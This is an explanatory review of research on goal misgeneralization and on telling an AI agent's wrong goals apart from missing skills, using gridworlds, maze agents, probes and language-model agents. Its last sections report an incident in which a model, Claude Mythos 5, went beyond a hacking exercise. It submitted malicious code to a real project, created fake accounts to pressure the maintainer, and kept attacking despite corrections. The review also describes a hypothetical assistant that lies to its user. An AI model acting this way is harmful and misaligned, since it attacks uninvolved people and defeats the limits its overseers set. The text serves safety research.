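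$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. If reward in the new setting is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$, they call the failure goal misgeneralization. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. They built these paths from simple rules, so the result shows only that the method can sort clear cases. They warn that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

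### Shah and colleagues' definition

An agent can pursue a wrong goal competently without being able to pursue the right one. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour doesn't fit that goal and does fit another one. They chose their examples using three criteria:

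- *Misgeneralization*: the model behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, before any further training.
- *Robust capabilities*: the model visibly keeps some clear capabilities in the new setting.
- *Attributable goal*: there is some non-trivial task on which the model does almost as well as possible in the new setting.

The capabilities criterion is weaker than the definition because it doesn't require the model to keep the capabilities needed for the intended goal. An example can therefore meet all three criteria without showing that the model could have done what its designers wanted.

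Shah and colleagues give one toy example where this is easy to check. An assistant books flights for a user called Alice by choosing the flight with the highest score:

$$\theta_{\text{cost}}\times\text{cost}+\theta_{\text{stops}}\times\text{stops}+\theta_{\text{night}}\times\text{night}$$

Alice wants cheap, non-stop, daytime flights, so her goal has weights of −1 on price, −5 on stops and −3 on flying at night. In both training examples, she chose the only non-stop flight, which happened to be at night. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit those choices equally well, and an assistant that learns them will look for expensive night flights. It still has the skill to book cheap daytime flights, because changing the weights on price and night flying would make it do so. Evaluators can't simply read off and change the goal of a neural network in this way, so they need other evidence that the skill is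 there.

### A flipped view and a misleading guide

In their clearest comparison, Shah and colleagues test one agent under two different shifts. The agent moves around a 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a guide that knew the order was often present for part of an episode, and the agent learned to follow the guide and remember the route.

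This agent got stuck when the researchers flipped its view upside down. When they instead replaced the guide with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles, losing more and more reward. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Since this was the same agent both times, differences in training can't explain why its navigation failed under one shift and survived the other.

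But the intended goal also requires the agent to handle a bad guide: it has to notice that its reward is falling, stop following, and find the right order by trial and error. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent receives its past rewards as input, so it could in principle work out that it is visiting the wrong spheres. Having this information doesn't show that it had learned to use it, since the guides in training were always right and it had no reason to learn when to distrust one.

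An evaluator could test for the missing skills by running the agent without a guide and checking whether it finds the order. The evaluator could also train the agent briefly with anti-experts and compare its learning speed with an untrained agent's. Until the agent passes tests like these, the experiment meets the three criteria but may not meet the definition.

### Shields, trees and unnecessary questions

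Shah and colleagues' *Monster Gridworld* includes a useful control. The agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields therefore stop being useful once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained one group of agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and then tested them for 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, these agents kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 200-step episodes collected fewer shields and more apples in the same test, and agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Agents could therefore learn to do well on the test, and the short training episodes had caused the difference.

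The control doesn't show that the agents with short training had the necessary skills, because it used different agents. Their own behaviour is better evidence, because they collected some apples, and walking to an apple takes the same skill as walking to a shield. They may not have learned that shields only matter when there are monsters. It is also harder to attribute a single goal to these agents, because their behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when needed.

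*Tree Gridworld* is less convincing. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent kept learning as it played, and as it got better at chopping, it cleared almost all the trees. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before eventually learning to leave enough standing. Shah and colleagues interpret the early behaviour as pursuing the goal of chopping as fast as possible. But the agent was so bad at chopping at first that there were usually plenty of trees, so it had little chance to learn that clearing them slows regrowth. This missing knowledge explains the failure at least as well as a wrong goal does.

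Gopher, the language model that asked "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2, showed the required skills more clearly. The task required it to recognise which values were unknown and then do the arithmetic. All ten of its worked examples had two unknowns, yet it asked the right number of questions when there were one or three, so it could evidently tell letters from numbers. Its arithmetic was less reliable. In one sample, it evaluated 6 + *u* as −4 when *u* was −4. But it correctly answered several sums without unknowns after asking an unnecessary question, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain why it asked.

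Gopher's worked examples all began with a question, so it may have just copied that pattern. "Ask at least one question" describes this habit accurately, but calling it a goal adds little. Adding one worked example without unknowns would quickly test whether Gopher could skip the question.

### Mazes where two goals conflict

Later experiments vary the training more systematically. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *distinguishing* if an agent pursuing the wrong goal there can do badly at the right one. In one of their games, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Levels with the cheese elsewhere are mostly distinguishing, because "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" lead to different places.

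Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place if distinguishing levels are too rare. Suppose the best possible score on any level is at most 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score, it can accept this one whenever

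$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

The theorem shows only that training can produce such an agent, but in the experiments it often did. In two of the games, agents with ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the third, the threshold was about 1%, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that concentrate on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. With 1% distinguishing levels, these methods taught the mouse to find the cheese, while ordinary training did not.

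The controls in this study are better than CoinRun's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored agents on both the intended goal and the wrong one. Agents that misgeneralized scored well on the wrong goal in the distinguishing levels, so they could still get through a maze in the levels where they failed at the intended goal. The researchers also trained other agents only on distinguishing levels. Since some test levels were impossible, these agents' scores showed how well an agent could realistically do. As in CoinRun, though, an agent that has always found cheese in the corner may not have learned to look for cheese.

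Another weakness of goal misgeneralization experiments is that researchers often decide which goal to attribute to an agent after watching what it does. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a description of an agent's preferences could predict choices that hadn't been used to write it. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairings of 24 objects.

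Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent. The chance that the agent prefers object A to object B is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. After fitting the scores on three-quarters of the data, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairings. Guessing would be right half the time. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young also recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, so they didn't mistake getting lost for a preference.

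Neither object in a new pairing is the correct one, so these tests show that agents have stable preferences, not that they have failed. They also show how hard it is to predict what an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line relied more on colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In Brown and Young's study, agents trained on two objects in turn still valued features of the first. The study used one type of network and trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, so other agents may learn differently.

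### Evidence from language models

Such an experiment is harder to run on a language model, partly because researchers often don't know exactly what its training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps it had learned to be informative whether or not the answer was harmful. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this one. In that case, the model had generalized correctly from faulty feedback. Shah and colleagues therefore list this only as a possible example.

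Related research deliberately trains models on bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn a narrow kind of misbehaviour and then behave worse in other settings. Three proposed remedies reduced or eliminated the problem on existing tests, but the misbehaviour could still appear when the context contained certain cues. So a tendency can spread beyond the training examples, and a test can miss it. This behaviour isn't goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense, because the training examples were themselves bad.

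*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies computer-using agents that sometimes cause harm when carrying out harmless requests. To find out why, the researchers examine the reasoning the agent writes as it works. If the agent planned the harmful step, they count it as unintended behaviour that better skills alone would not fix. If it was trying to do something harmless and made a mistake, such as misreading the screen, they count it as a capability limitation. This is more informative than looking only at the outcome, although a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its action. A planned harm also doesn't prove that the model learned a wrong goal from correct feedback.

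Clymer and colleagues' reward models, which often favoured responses that merely resembled internet text, may be the closest match to Shah and colleagues' definition. The main doubt is whether the models could already judge the responses correctly. A stronger experiment would test each required skill separately, using questions on which the intended goal and the suspected wrong one don't conflict.

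### Can evaluators separate the two failures outside games?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, considers the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. All the examples in the review came from demonstrations, not from systems in everyday use, and some relied on crude differences between training and testing. Shah and colleagues found the anti-expert behaviour in an agent they hadn't designed to misgeneralize, but they tested it in a simulation and chose the misleading guide themselves.

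Hadshar also argues that a wrong goal and a lack of skill are hard to separate in realistic settings. For example, researchers found that a program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion cancerous if the photograph contained a ruler. One could say the program competently pursues the goal of detecting rulers, but it also fails to detect cancer, which is an ordinary lack of competence.

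The objection is a good one for this example. Shah and colleagues list the program's capability as "image feature detection", which is much broader than recognising cancer. An evaluator could test for the narrower skill by running the program on photographs without rulers. If it still separates cancerous lesions from harmless ones, it has the required skill and the rulers cause its errors. If it doesn't, it may never have learned that skill, and the case wouldn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition. The objection is weaker for the agent that collected too many keys, because that agent visibly opened chests.

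*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a related difficulty in agents that set their own targets. An agent has to understand its own abilities to judge whether it can reach a target, and therefore whether the target is worth pursuing. It may therefore choose a bad target because it lacks a skill. Evaluators can still use the distinction between goals and capabilities to describe the agent's behaviour, but they should include judging targets among the skills they test.

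Hadshar points out that researchers see only what a system does, so they can't be sure that it has learned a goal. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, acknowledged this in an interview for the review, saying, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." Hadshar replies that this may not matter, because a capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever is happening inside it.

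That reply works for the situations researchers have tested, but a goal and a rule of thumb can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Letting the CoinRun agent through the wall exposed one such difference. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes another approach, looking inside the model as well as at its behaviour. It argues that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, because a system with bad goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals.

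### A wrong goal or a wrong concept?

One could also object that "goal" adds nothing to the older idea that a model learned the wrong concept. If every training photograph of a wolf has snow in it, an image classifier may learn to detect snow and call it "wolf". Shah and colleagues describe this as the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, but one could make the same point more simply by saying that the classifier learned snow instead of wolves.

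That seems right for classifiers, but the word "goal" is more useful for an agent that has to take many different actions to reach the same result. The mouse trained to go to the corner takes a different route in every maze, and we can predict where each route will end from its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, but with the shortcut in what the agent pursues rather than in how it chooses each action.

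A system can also have the right concept and still pursue something else. Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an assistant that learned to book restaurants by arranging Alice's dinners with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, it knows that she would rather meet by video call but tries to talk her into going out, falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Teaching it more about her preferences wouldn't help, because it already knows them. The existing game experiments are only weak evidence of this kind of failure, because an agent that runs past a coin may recognise the coin and ignore it, or may not know what a coin is.

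## How can evaluators tell inability from unused ability in language-model agents?

A language model becomes an *agent* when a program lets it take a series of actions, such as moving through a maze, and shows it the result of each one. To tell whether an agent that failed a task lacked a skill or left one unused, an evaluator needs to know how well it could have done using all its skills.

### Predicting a full-effort score

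Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define *goal-directedness* as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Write $R_\pi$ for the agent's score on a task, $R_{\pi_0}$ for the score from acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ for the best score possible with the agent's level of capability, $c$. Goal-directedness compares their averages:

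$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

A value of 1 means the agent made full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak agent can still get a 1 if it does as well as its skills allow.

Nobody can observe the full-effort score directly, so Everitt and colleagues predict it from sub-tasks. Their agents work in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate sub-task, the agent only estimates the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors.

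A simulation then combines the two. It takes the true heights from a real trial, adds a recorded error to each, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and returns the true height of the tower they would make. The researchers ran it 10,000 times for each task and setting.

Suppose the blocks are 10, 9 and 8 cm tall. The possible towers are 19, 18 and 17 cm, so random choices average 18. If the simulation draws errors of +0.1, −0.5 and +0.6, the blocks seem to be 10.1, 8.5 and 8.6 cm tall, and it picks the first and third, for a tower of 18 cm. Say it gets 19 cm in 90% of runs and 18 cm in the rest, an average of 18.9. If the agent's real towers average 18.5 cm, its goal-directedness is

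$$\frac{18.5-18}{18.9-18} \approx 0.56$$

Simply dividing 18.5 by 18.9 would give 98% and make the agent look almost perfect. Clymer and colleagues' elicitation ratio has the same weakness.

Three other tasks need more skills. In one, the agent knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. In another, it also has to build the towers, while the program replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task adds the noisy measurements. The sub-tasks for these three include listing possible arrangements, working out their heights and building a specified arrangement.

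### Why did the agents measure so little?

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, the newest from early 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to measure the blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one trial, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, but continued without doing so. With single readings, a 9 cm block will look taller than a 10 cm block about 23% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each block reduces this to about 1%.

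Taking fewer measurements can also be sensible. In another trial, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of four blocks once, remeasured only the two that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower. The low towers are therefore better evidence of unused ability than the number of measurements is.

Models often do worse when they have more text to keep track of, which could explain the drop. To check, the researchers had the Gemini models estimate each height in turn within one long conversation and then build the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they received the whole task at once, so the length of the text was not the main cause. But the researchers had also told the models when to measure, much as CADET's supplied answers came with a list of steps, so the check doesn't rule out poor planning.

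Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the model can work out how the sub-tasks fit together. They judged from the logs that models nearly always had the right general plan, such as measuring the blocks before comparing arrangements. On the three tasks with two towers, however, all the models needed a hint before they reliably took into account that their first arrangement might not be the best.

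An agent may also know that it should measure first without knowing how much measurement a task requires. In the height sub-task, its only aim is accuracy, but in the tower task it has to work out how accurate it needs to be. No sub-task tests that judgement, so a model that lacked it would get a low goal-directedness score because of a capability deficit. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark is evidence against this explanation, but only for one trial.

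Encouragement is a cleaner test of effort because it adds no information about blocks. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, so it had evidently left some of its ability unused. Even with encouragement, it scored well below the prediction. The rest of the gap could come from poor planning or from a habit that one sentence can't change.

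The goal-directedness measure also assumes that models use more of their ability on short sub-tasks than on long tasks. If a model used only part of its ability on both, its predicted and actual scores would both be low, and its goal-directedness could still be close to 1. A high value is therefore weak evidence that a model has no unused ability. A low value might also reflect a competing goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and this training may lead a model to stop measuring early.

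### Mazes and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues used simpler tasks in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in a maze in as few steps as possible. It could see the whole maze, so a failure couldn't come from poor memory or exploration. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% of the time in the largest.

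To test whether the agent depended on particular layouts, the researchers rotated and reflected the mazes, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve difficulty because the size, wall density and shortest-path length stay the same. Across 300 pairs of mazes, the changes did not significantly affect the agent's performance. This is evidence against the agent following a simple rule such as "go right", which explained the CoinRun agent's behaviour.

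In other mazes, the agent had to fetch a key to open a locked door. It reached the goal in all 100 trials, so it could handle a task with an intermediate step. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In an open area, at most half of random moves would do so.

The agent could navigate, so this looks like a mild case of goal misgeneralization. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt may have contributed, because it explained at length how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick one up before opening a door.

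They also built mazes with two equally short paths and put a key on one of them. Each maze had a matched copy without the key, so any difference in behaviour should come from the key and not from the layout. The agent picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of trials with the key and 75.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance with only about 100 pairs. The study doesn't report how often the agent took the same path in the mazes without a key, so the 67% may partly reflect a preference for that path.

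### Decoding the agent's map

An agent may also make a wrong move because it has misread the maze. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues used *probes*, small networks trained to predict something from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. Their main probe predicted what was in each square of the maze. It was right about 70% of the time, and the positions it predicted for the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average.

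The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The probe's mistakes weaken this conclusion. Overall, about 87% of the agent's moves fit the real maze, while 82.5% fit the decoded map. Even in the largest mazes, 61% of the moves that were wrong on the map were right in the real maze. The agent evidently had information that the probe missed, so some moves that look wrong on the map may reflect the probe's errors rather than the agent's.

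Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves. It got the first move right 66% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned and 42% of the time from activations recorded before, compared with 25% for guessing. From the activations recorded before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. That 0.1% baseline is easy to beat because a path often continues in the same direction for several steps.

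A powerful probe might solve the maze itself instead of reading the agent's plan. The researchers made this less likely by having the probe predict all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use one predicted move to work out the next. Their largest probe also did no better overall than a medium-sized one, whereas a probe that was solving mazes itself should improve with size.

### Information that a model contains but may not use

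Probes seem well suited to finding unused ability. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer 74% of the time on questions the model had just answered wrongly, compared with 2% for guessing among about 50 possible answers. But this result does not establish that the model knew the answer and failed to use it, for two reasons.

The probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with probes that identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. They gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. (These control tasks test the probe, not the model.) A probe's *selectivity* is its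 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Larger network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have done so mostly by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in the control task make an unnatural comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

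Arghal and colleagues varied the size of their plan probe but don't report a test with random labels. Such a test would be especially useful for their map, because a linear probe got only 39% of squares right in mazes where the larger network got 76%.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately detected properties that models didn't need for their task. Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information and checking whether the output changes. In *activation patching*, for example, they copy activations from one run of the model into another.

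*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probing with activation patching in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image containing the objects, but patching those activations didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. A probe can therefore detect information that doesn't affect the answer and miss information that does.

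Arghal and colleagues also tried patching, using activations copied from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, while patching every layer at once always did. Replacing every layer's activations for the whole maze is close to showing the agent a different maze, so it reveals little about which information the agent uses. Their probes show that the model contains a rough map, but not that the agent uses it to choose moves.

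Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a programming model lists of two to four steps to carry out, such as checking a list for palindromes. They extracted a signal for the next step from 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and could translate this signal into English before the model began the step. When they inserted the signal into a program in another language, the model carried out at least part of the same step about 87% of the time on average, so the signal evidently influences what the model does.

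However, the model's performance stayed largely intact when the researchers prevented those 122 heads from reading the instructions. It dropped sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. Models can produce the same result in several ways, so an intervention that changes nothing doesn't prove that the model ignores the information.

### Stating one action and taking another

Some agents write down the right action and then do something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which each button gives a random reward and some buttons give more on average. A good player has to try all the buttons before settling on one. The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to use a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if the player has rarely tried it. The model had to calculate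 the scores and press the button with the highest score.

The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even in those cases, it pressed the best button it had already tried (58%) more often than the right one (21%). The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%. Poor arithmetic can't explain these errors, because the model had already found the answer. When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm. It could evidently choose well once it had the information, but it didn't explore enough to get it.

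Rewarding smaller Gemma models for good results made them explore more. For the reasons discussed under further training, this improvement doesn't show whether they already had the skill.

How often a model reasons correctly matters as much as the gap between its reasoning and its actions. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three options and a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's reasoning was correct on just 13.7% of steps, so most of its trouble was in the reasoning. It acted on its correct reasoning only 41.6% of the time, which on its own would look like a large amount of unused ability.

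In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), including several of Arghal's co-authors, looked for a similar gap in mazes. They interrupted GPT-OSS-20B as it reasoned to see which move it favoured and what it believed about the maze. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. In a more systematic analysis, they found 161 points where the model's preference switched from a good move to a bad one. In 66 of these, it answered all six questions about the maze's current state correctly both before and after the switch.

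The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, so some of what it wrote afterwards may have had little effect on the choice. But adding a sentence in favour of its second choice always switched the move when the model was less than 70% confident, and did so 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% confident. Pushing its activations towards a target move worked only 3.6% of the time, no better than pushing them in a random direction.

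### Newer agents and missing sub-goals

Newer models also stop early on long tasks. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, simulated business tasks of increasing length. Some agents gave their final answer after completing less than a quarter of their goals, with more than half of their permitted tool calls left. Such answers made up 2.4% of failed final answers on the shortest tasks and 54% on the longest.

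These agents resemble the ones that measured too few blocks, but unused tool calls don't necessarily mean unused ability. An agent may mistakenly treat the task as finished, or lose track of it when the program condenses its history into a summary. The benchmark has no equivalent of Everitt and colleagues' predicted score, so it can't be used to estimate how much more these agents could have done.

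Li, Krishnan and Padman (*Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, 2026) tested whether agents that choose badly have understood their situation. They asked 18 systems to choose an action and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situation, such as what the agent was carrying. Most of the systems pick from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where they had answered every factual question correctly.

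This suggests a failure to use what they knew only if the facts are enough to determine the right action. Li and colleagues turn this into a test that doesn't involve the model. Let $S$ be all the situations that share the same factual answers, and $G(s)$ the set of correct actions in situation $s$. The questions are sufficient if

$$\bigcap_{s\in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset$$

which means that at least one action is correct in all of those situations. If the facts are the same in two situations but one requires going left and the other right, an agent can know every fact and still have to guess.

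The researchers then built 1,200 situations that pass this test. Each has a history of events and an ordered list of rules, and the agent must apply the first rule whose condition is true. A fast commercial model called JEV chose correctly 79% of the time from the history, but always chose correctly when given only a list of the facts. It could read the facts from the history almost perfectly, and adding its own answers about them to the history raised its accuracy to 97%. This is strong evidence of a transfer failure, because the added answers came from JEV itself.

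GPT-6.1, the only system that reasoned before choosing, got 93% right from the history, and its own answers didn't help. It had read all the relevant facts correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its errors probably came from misreading. In the simulated environments of the main test, between 34 and 96% of the actions marked wrong after it had read every fact correctly, depending on the environment, were as good as the ones in the answer key.

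JEV's failures had a different cause in a simulated household, where it had to do jobs such as heating an object and putting it away. Giving it the facts relevant to its decision raised its accuracy by only 5 points, while giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching the object, raised it by 16. On its own, JEV named the next sub-goal correctly only 67% of the time. An evaluator who had tested JEV only on the facts would have attributed its errors to unused ability, when they came largely from an inability to work out the next sub-goal.

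## Why does the diagnosis matter for alignment?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. When a system causes harm, its developer has to decide what to change, and a fix for one cause may not help with another, or may even make it worse.

### Better planning towards a wrong goal

Ngo and colleagues make this argument with an agent that has two learned parts. Its *transition model*, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the next state of the world from the last state and the agent's action. Its *reward model*, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts how much reward each state brings. The agent predicts where each of several plans would lead and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. A better transition model should reduce blunders. But if the reward model is biased towards certain states, better predictions also help the agent reach those states.

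Consider the mouse that learned to go to the corner of the maze instead of to the cheese. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with a poor map it reaches the corner in 40% of mazes and, because it wanders, finds the cheese by chance in 30%. With a perfect map, it goes straight to the corner every time and passes the cheese in only 5% of mazes, so better navigation cuts its score on the intended task to a sixth of what it was. Skill hurt the agent with the misleading guide in the same way, since it earned less reward than it would have by moving randomly.

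The argument assumes that an agent's reward model is separate from its transition model and stays the same while the transition model improves. Some agents are built like this, but a language model is a single network, and further training can change its knowledge and its aims together. Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how far such networks plan towards goals. Some apparent goal errors are actually recognition errors. An agent that wants coins but mistakes gems for them would do better if it could tell them apart. Greater skill does harm only where the learned goal conflicts with the intended one. If the cheese in a maze is in the corner, a better map helps an agent whether it seeks the cheese or the corner. Ngo and colleagues write that a better transition model "could" make goal misgeneralization worse. They don't predict that it will, but the possibility is a reason to check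 an agent's goal before improving its skills.

### Two mistaken repairs

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes customer records. It may be pursuing the goal "free as much space as possible". If so, and the developer mistakes the problem for a skill gap and teaches the agent more about the file system, the agent will find and delete records it used to miss.

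The opposite mistake is to treat confusion as misalignment. Perhaps the agent mistook the live records for old backups. A developer who blames its values might train it on examples of agents refusing to delete valuable data. The agent already refuses to delete data it recognises as valuable, so this training would teach it little or make it reluctant to delete anything, and it still couldn't tell live records from backups. The developer may also conclude that earlier alignment training failed, when that training had nothing to do with the mistake.

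A simple control is to label the folders and run the task again. If the agent then leaves the records alone, it was probably confused the first time. If it still deletes them, missing information wasn't the problem, though several other explanations remain.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts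 to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model's reasoning called these people "personas", so it may have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. According to the news site Cyber Daily, AISI also explained that a configuration error had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Such an error can explain why a model got no further by permitted means, but it doesn't explain why the model then attacked a stranger.

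If confusion was the cause, correct information should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, reworded the parts that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 corrections, including that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainers were not authorised targets. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer.

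After about four corrections, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued attacking in every run, even with all 16 corrections. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" (22 of 25 runs).

So missing information can't be the whole explanation. Nor can an inability to see that the attack was harmful, because Mythos 5 identified it as harmful when asked. But the question was itself a cue, much as a question about girls seems to have prompted models to count Alice. The answers show that Mythos 5 could judge the attack harmful, but not that it did so during the attack. It might have failed to apply that judgement in the middle of a long task, which would be a transfer failure. Or it might have made the judgement and given it too little weight compared with finishing the exercise,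 which is closer to a wrong goal.

JEV, the fast commercial model, chose much better once researchers showed it its own answers about the facts. Mythos 5's summary was in effect the model's own notes, but its attack rate did not change when the summary stated that real people would suffer the consequences. This is some evidence against a transfer failure. However, the summary still listed the next steps of the attack, so a fairer test would also remove those steps.

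The replications were also simulations, so any model output that described the surroundings as simulated was correct. This probably matters less for Mythos 5, because only 9% of its runs included reasoning about whether its tool results were simulated.

### Biased reasoning and its remedies

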